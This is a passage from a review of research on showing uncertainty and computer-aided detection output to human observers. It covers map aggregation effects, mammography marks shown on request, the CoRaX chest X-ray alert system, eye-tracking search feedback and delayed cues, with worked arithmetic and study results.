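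Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, showed 161 people maps of subjects such as crime and housing, with circles representing the figures for each US state. One group saw sharp circles, while the other saw circles that were fuzzier where the figures were less certain. Fuzziness lowered trust, and lowered it further when more of the map was uncertain. Trust in maps with mostly low uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust in maps that showed no uncertainty. People doubted the accuracy of the data more than the honesty of the mapmaker.

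People are sensible to trust uncertain figures less, so lower trust doesn't by itself justify leaving uncertainty off the map. The experiment also did not test whether people then made better or worse decisions. For an analyst, the useful measure would be whether trust falls where the classifier is wrong and stays high elsewhere.

These experiments used statistical maps for the public. The recent work discussed here on satellite products and aerial emergencies compares labels with reference data, which tests the classifier but not the display. Users did test one recent object-detection display, the coloured box borders of Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, but on street scenes. Anyone choosing an uncertainty layer for damage assessment or for searching satellite images therefore has to rely on evidence from simpler pictures and different tasks.

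### How zooming out erases a small target

A well-chosen colour scheme is no help if the target disappears before the program draws it. Satellite maps are too large to show at full size, so software combines pixels as the user zooms out. Suppose a building covers 2 by 2 pixels, each with a 50% chance of being damaged, and the surrounding pixels have a 2% chance. After three zoom steps that each halve the width and height, one screen pixel stands for a block of 8 by 8. Its average is:

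(4 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.02) ÷ 64 = 0.05

The building's value has dropped from 50% to 5%, while the neighbouring blocks are at 2%. Averaging the entropy similarly reduces the building's 1 bit to 0.20 bits for the block, compared with 0.14 in the blocks around it. If the software instead shows the most common class in each block, the building disappears because it covers only 4 of the 64 pixels. If it keeps one pixel from each block, the building has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing.

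Showing the highest probability in each block preserves the building at 50%, but also every false peak. As with a single alert for a large scene, false alarms become more likely as each block combines more places. A count of the high-scoring pixels in each block, or a list of the strongest ones, would show the analyst where to zoom in without filling the map with false spots.

Some targets vanish even at full size because map makers often remove isolated pixels. WorldCereal, for example, applies a majority filter, which gives each pixel the most common label in the window around it. A 3-by-3-pixel filter would give the whole 2-by-2 building the label of its surroundings, because the building fills only four of the nine places in the window around each of its pixels. Singh and colleagues note that such filters usually change the labels without adjusting the probabilities. Where a label has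 changed, the uncertainty layer still describes the old one.

Averaging pixel probabilities over a building has the same weakness. If a tenth of a roof has collapsed and its pixels have a 90% probability of damage, while the rest have 5%, the building's average is 13.5%. A rule that used the part of the roof with the highest probability would detect the collapse, but it would also mistake more shadows and chimneys for damage.

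Large scenes bring another kind of averaging, because many classifiers process them in overlapping patches and then blend the results. Sialelli and colleagues show how this can understate doubt. Suppose one patch puts the height of some trees at 10 metres and another at 20, each with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging the two variances gives a blended estimate of 15 metres, still with a standard deviation of 2, as if the patches agreed. The correct variance adds the spread between the estimates:

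2² + 5² = 29, so the standard deviation is about 5.4 metres

The omission matters most at boundaries, such as the edge of a forest, where overlapping patches tend to disagree.

Averages over whole regions can look far too precise if the map ignores correlation between pixel errors. If 10,000 pixels each have an error of 3 metres and the errors are independent, the error of their average is only 3 centimetres. With a correlation of just 0.05 between every pair of pixels, it is 67 centimetres. A map that summarises uncertainty by district can also hide an uncertain building, as well as make the district's average look more certain than it is. Designers can check whether small features get lost by placing a small target with known probabilities in a test map and zooming out until it disappears.

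## Displays meant to protect independent judgment and the search of unmarked areas

Most of the displays described so far show the detector's output as soon as the image appears and differ mainly in how they draw it. A designer can also hold the output back until the observer asks about a particular place or finishes a report. Other displays need no detector and use an eye tracker to show which parts of an image the observer has not yet searched.

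### Marks on request

Radiologists often look at a cancer and judge it harmless. An ordinary prompt does little to correct this mistake, because it marks a place they have already dismissed. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski and colleagues, 2010) presents a mammogram workstation that hides the detector's marks until the reader clicks on a suspicious spot. If the detector has a mark there, the program shows a score and outlines the region in a colour between yellow (low suspicion) and red (high suspicion). Readers cannot display all the marks at once.

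Nine readers examined 120 cases with and without this help. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that radiologists had missed at the original screening. With the help, the share of cancers that readers located correctly, averaged over false-positive rates of up to 10%, rose from 25.1% to 34.8%. Reading time hardly changed (84.7 seconds per case without marks and 85.9 with them). The researchers also calculated how well a program would have done by averaging each reader's own suspicion scores with the detector's.

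| Readers | No marks | Marks on request | Scores averaged by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-radiologists trained to read mammograms | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Four screening radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |

The radiologists gained little, and one of the four did worse with the marks. They might have done better by letting the program combine the scores, although with four people the difference could easily be due to chance.

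Hiding the marks spared readers many false ones. The detector had marked 587 regions, 41 of them on a cancer. On average, readers opened 33 of the correct marks and 272 of the false ones, so 11% of the marks they saw were correct, compared with 7% of the full set. A reader's own suspicion removes the most obvious false marks but leaves many others.

Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, compared marks shown on request with ordinary prompts. Twelve readers examined 200 cases twice, once with each format. In the session with prompts, they recorded their findings before and after the prompts appeared. The researchers measured performance by the area under part of an ROC curve that counts only correctly located cancers. This area was 0.57 without help, did not change with prompts, and was 0.62 with marks on request. The reported significance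 test (p = .009) compares marks on request with unaided reading, so it does not show that marks on request are better than prompts.

The two formats differed in content as well as timing. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the prompts were plain outlines, while the marks shown on request came with a suspicion score. Readers may have benefited from the score rather than from having to request the marks.

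### Places that nobody queries

*Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) found no such benefit in a laboratory version. Just over 40 people without medical training searched synthetic images resembling breast tissue for clusters of tiny calcium specks, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each person searched 100 images with marks available on request and 100 without, and 40 images in each set contained a cluster. The marks, hidden until requested, covered 36 of the 40 clusters and an average of two places per image where there was no cluster.

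| Measure | No marks | Marks on request |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| False reports per image | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Share of the image searched | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Time per image | 12.1 s | 13.4 s |

None of these differences was significant. People did pay attention to the scores, since they were more likely to report a cluster when the score was high. They also acted on correct marks more often than on false ones with similar scores (typically 93% of correct marks and 71% of false ones), so they were still using what they saw in the image.

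The marks probably did not help because they stayed hidden until a person clicked on a suspicious place, and people never clicked on many of the clusters they missed. A typical person missed about 14 of the 40 clusters. The same person opened the marks on about 15 clusters and rejected only one of them. Of the other 13 or so missed clusters, at most four had no mark, which leaves about nine that the detector had marked but the person never clicked on.

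Samulski and colleagues accept that their design cannot prevent oversights of this kind. On average, readers in their experiment left only 5 of the 41 correctly marked regions both unopened and unreported. But those readers knew roughly how many cases contained cancer, and had to mark at least one finding unless a case was obviously normal. Readers in a screening clinic, where cancers are rare, have much less reason to click.

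Kunar tested rarer targets, with cancers in 10% of images. People first gave an answer and could then choose to see any cue the detector had placed on the image. They asked to see cues for only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when cues appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

Clicking on a place and finding no mark can also influence people. In the experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, a typical person made about 108 such clicks and reported a cluster after only about 1% of them. The researchers suggest that the absence of a mark reassured people that a doubtful place was harmless. It usually was, but the detector had missed four clusters, and anyone who clicked on one of those would have been reassured too. Marks shown on request can therefore encourage automation bias, much as blank areas do in an ordinary display.

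People were also more likely to accept false marks when they had asked for them. In an earlier experiment by the same team with ordinary prompts, a typical person looked at 48 false marks, and people accepted about 14% of them. With marks on request, a typical person saw only 10 but accepted about 70%. That is roughly seven accepted false marks per person in each experiment.

A second experiment tested whether an overall score could make people search harder without telling them where to look. A number from 1 to 10 below each image showed how likely the image was to contain a cluster, and people could still request marks. They spent longer on images with high scores and made over a third more false reports when the score was above 7. They did not find significantly more clusters, even in images with the top score.

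### Alerts after the reader has finished

Samulski and colleagues suggest an addition to their workstation that would address unqueried places. When the reader finishes a case, it could show the most suspicious regions that the reader never opened. A newer system, CoRaX (short for Collaborative Radiology Expert), also waits until the radiologist has finished, and then looks for findings that the report leaves out. Awasthi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Integration of AI and Human Expertise*, describe how it works on chest X-rays:

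1. An eye tracker records where the radiologist looks while examining the X-ray.
2. A program converts the radiologist's report into a list of standard labels, such as "lung opacity".
3. A classifier examines the image and produces its own list.
4. The system removes the reported labels from the classifier's list. If nothing remains, it raises no alert.
5. For each remaining label, another network uses the gaze recording to estimate where the finding is, and the system asks the radiologist to look there again.

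The comparison of the two lists determines whether there is an alert, and the gaze recording determines where it points.

The researchers had no collection of real misses, so they simulated them by deleting some of the findings from the reports on 271 X-rays. The reports originally mentioned 332 findings of five kinds.

| Findings deleted | Number deleted | Recovered by CoRaX | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
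| Chosen at random | 93 | 71 (76%) | 9 |
| Those with an "uncertain" label | 146 | 115 (79%) | 10 |

About nine in ten alerts were correct, but the test contained unusually many misses. If only 3 of every 100 X-rays had a missed finding, the rates in the first row would give about 23 correct alerts and 33 false ones per 1,000 X-rays, so 41% of the alerts would be correct. That would still compare well with most of the boxes discussed earlier.

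A more serious limitation is that the gaze recordings came from radiologists who had seen and reported every finding that the researchers later deleted. A radiologist who overlooks a finding may never look at it, and the recording would then offer little help in locating it. Awasthi and colleagues aim the system mainly at findings that radiologists look at but fail to recognise or report, but radiologists may also look differently at a finding they don't recognise than at one they are about to describe. Even with these favourable recordings, about a fifth of the correct alerts in the second test pointed to a region that did not overlap the right one.

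Nobody has yet tested how radiologists respond to the system's alerts. In the first test, the researchers counted an alert as accepted if it matched the original report. RSNA's *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography* describes this as radiologists accepting almost 86% of the system's referrals, but that figure also includes cases where the system correctly raised no alert.

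CoRaX cannot recover a finding that its classifier misses. In the second test it found only 17 of the 29 deleted cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The radiologist would get no alert for the other 12, and could take that to mean the report was complete. Readers might also search less carefully if they expect a check afterwards. Kunar describes an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew prompts would follow covered less of the image in their first search than people who worked without prompts.

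### Showing which areas the observer has searched

A display of searched areas does not depend on a detector, so it could in principle help with targets that the detector misses. Two findings cited in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) give good reason to expect a benefit. In the first, radiologists never looked directly at about a third of the lung nodules they missed. In the second, people who viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked where they had looked were no better at this than at guessing where someone else had looked.

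In six experiments by Drew and Williams, 109 observers searched for a faint coloured shape in outdoor photographs or, in one experiment, artificial textures. In the first three experiments, people could hold down a key to see a red tint over the areas they had not looked at, or over the areas they had. Neither version made them more accurate or faster. In the fourth experiment, grey panels covered the whole scene and cleared as people looked at them. Searches took much longer but were no more accurate.

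In the fifth experiment, after a person answered, the display showed only the 10 of 24 regions they had viewed least, and they could then change their answer. People found 80% of targets with this reminder and 71% without it. But the highlighted regions contained the target on only about 8% of the trials that had one, and people did no better on those trials. Since people missed 29% of targets without the reminder, even a perfect second search of the highlighted regions could have recovered little more than a quarter of the misses. The benefit disappeared in the sixth experiment, where targets were more common, and Drew and Williams regard the earlier gain as a chance result.

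*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) concentrated on rare targets, present in 10% of images. In three experiments, people looked for Waldo in crowded scenes from the "Where's Waldo?" picture books. In the fourth, they looked for a letter T among Ls. Separate groups searched with and without each display.

| Task and display | Targets found without it | Targets found with it | False alarms without it | False alarms with it |
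|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo: grey cover clears where the person looks | 65% | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| Waldo: grey cover appears over areas already visited | 66% | 53% | 9% | 10% |
| Waldo: grey cover clears automatically, section by section | 71% | 59% | 22% | 27% |
| T among Ls: grey cover clears where the person looks | 35% | 37% | 2% | 6% |
| T among Ls: grey cover appears over areas already visited | 35% | 32% | 2% | 3% |

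The first display seemed to help, but the next two did harm. When visited sections turned grey, people gave up on images without Waldo after 19 seconds instead of 30, and returned less often to sections they had already seen. Each section contained many figures, so one visit was rarely enough to rule out that Waldo was there. Peltier and Becker designed the letter task to avoid this problem by putting only one item in each section. In that task the displays did no measurable harm, but they did not help either.

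An eye tracker records where people have looked, but people can look straight at a target without recognising it. If a display marks that place as searched, it may discourage them from looking again and finding the target.

Gaze data may be more useful for deciding when to stop. In *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (Deza, Peters and colleagues, 2017), people searched simulated aerial video for a person and decided whether that person was holding a weapon. The researchers first measured how accuracy increased with search time, the number of eye movements and how visible a target would have been from where the observer looked. Their aid used these measurements to estimate when further searching would add little, and an on-screen indicator then recommended moving on. If the observer stopped too early, the aid could suggest exploring the rest of the image. With the aid, people worked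 about 1.5 times as efficiently without losing accuracy.

This is closer to an imagery analyst's work than the mammogram experiments are, but the gain was in speed. People could search more images in the same time, so they would find more targets in total if unsearched images were waiting. The aid relied on accuracy measured in advance for a known kind of target, and half the clips contained a person. An analyst looking for several kinds of rare object would need new measurements for each.

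### Delaying the cue or warning about it

Delaying the cue had more effect than most displays of searched areas. In Kunar's second experiment, 20 people judged each mammogram without a cue, then saw any cue from the detector and answered again. They missed 21% of the rare cancers, compared with 29% when cues appeared with the image, and raised no more false alarms. The improvement came from images where the cue was in the wrong place. When the cue was on the cancer, people missed more cancers with the delay (11% against 6%). When a cancer had no cue, the delay made no reliable difference. Kunar did not compare either format with a group that never saw cues.

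Another easy approach is to tell observers to search beyond the marks. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested this in three experiments with 40 people each. In each experiment, half the people read about the benefits of the cues and half about their costs. A mild warning that cues could cause people to miss a cancer had no effect. A stronger version said that the cues were often incorrect and told people to ignore them. When half the images contained a cancer, people who read this stronger warning missed fewer cancers outside a misplaced cue than those told to use the cues. They also made fewer false alarms and did no worse when the cue was correct.

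The warning did not help people find cancers in images without a cue. When only 10% of images contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. The comparison group had been encouraged to use the cues, so part of the difference may come from that encouragement rather than the warning.

### Unmarked targets compared with unaided search

None of these experiments shows that people find more of the targets a detector leaves unmarked when they use it than when they search alone. The most encouraging result for marks on request comes from experiments by Drew and colleagues, described by Kunar, in which people searched for a T among Ls. Automatic cues again made the search for unmarked targets worse than searching without cues. Cues that people had to request also made it worse, but by less, though Drew and colleagues did not directly compare the two kinds of cue.

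Soft highlighting raised detection of low-scoring restaurants above the unaided level, but those restaurants usually had a faint tint, so they were not strictly unmarked. If the detector scores a target no higher than the background, its output cannot direct anyone to the target. A display can then help only indirectly, for example by saving time on other places or prompting a second search. Deza, Peters and colleagues showed that an aid can save time, but none of these experiments tested whether observers would spend the saved time on unmarked areas.

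Evidence is lacking partly because studies would need to be very large. Suppose people working alone find 60% of the targets that a detector misses, and a new display raises this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 350 decisions on unmarked targets with the display and as many without it. If 1% of images contain a target and the detector misses one target in ten, only one image in 1,000 has an unmarked target, so each condition would require about 350,000 readings. Researchers could use fewer readings by making targets more common, but detection of unmarked targets suffers most when targets are rare.
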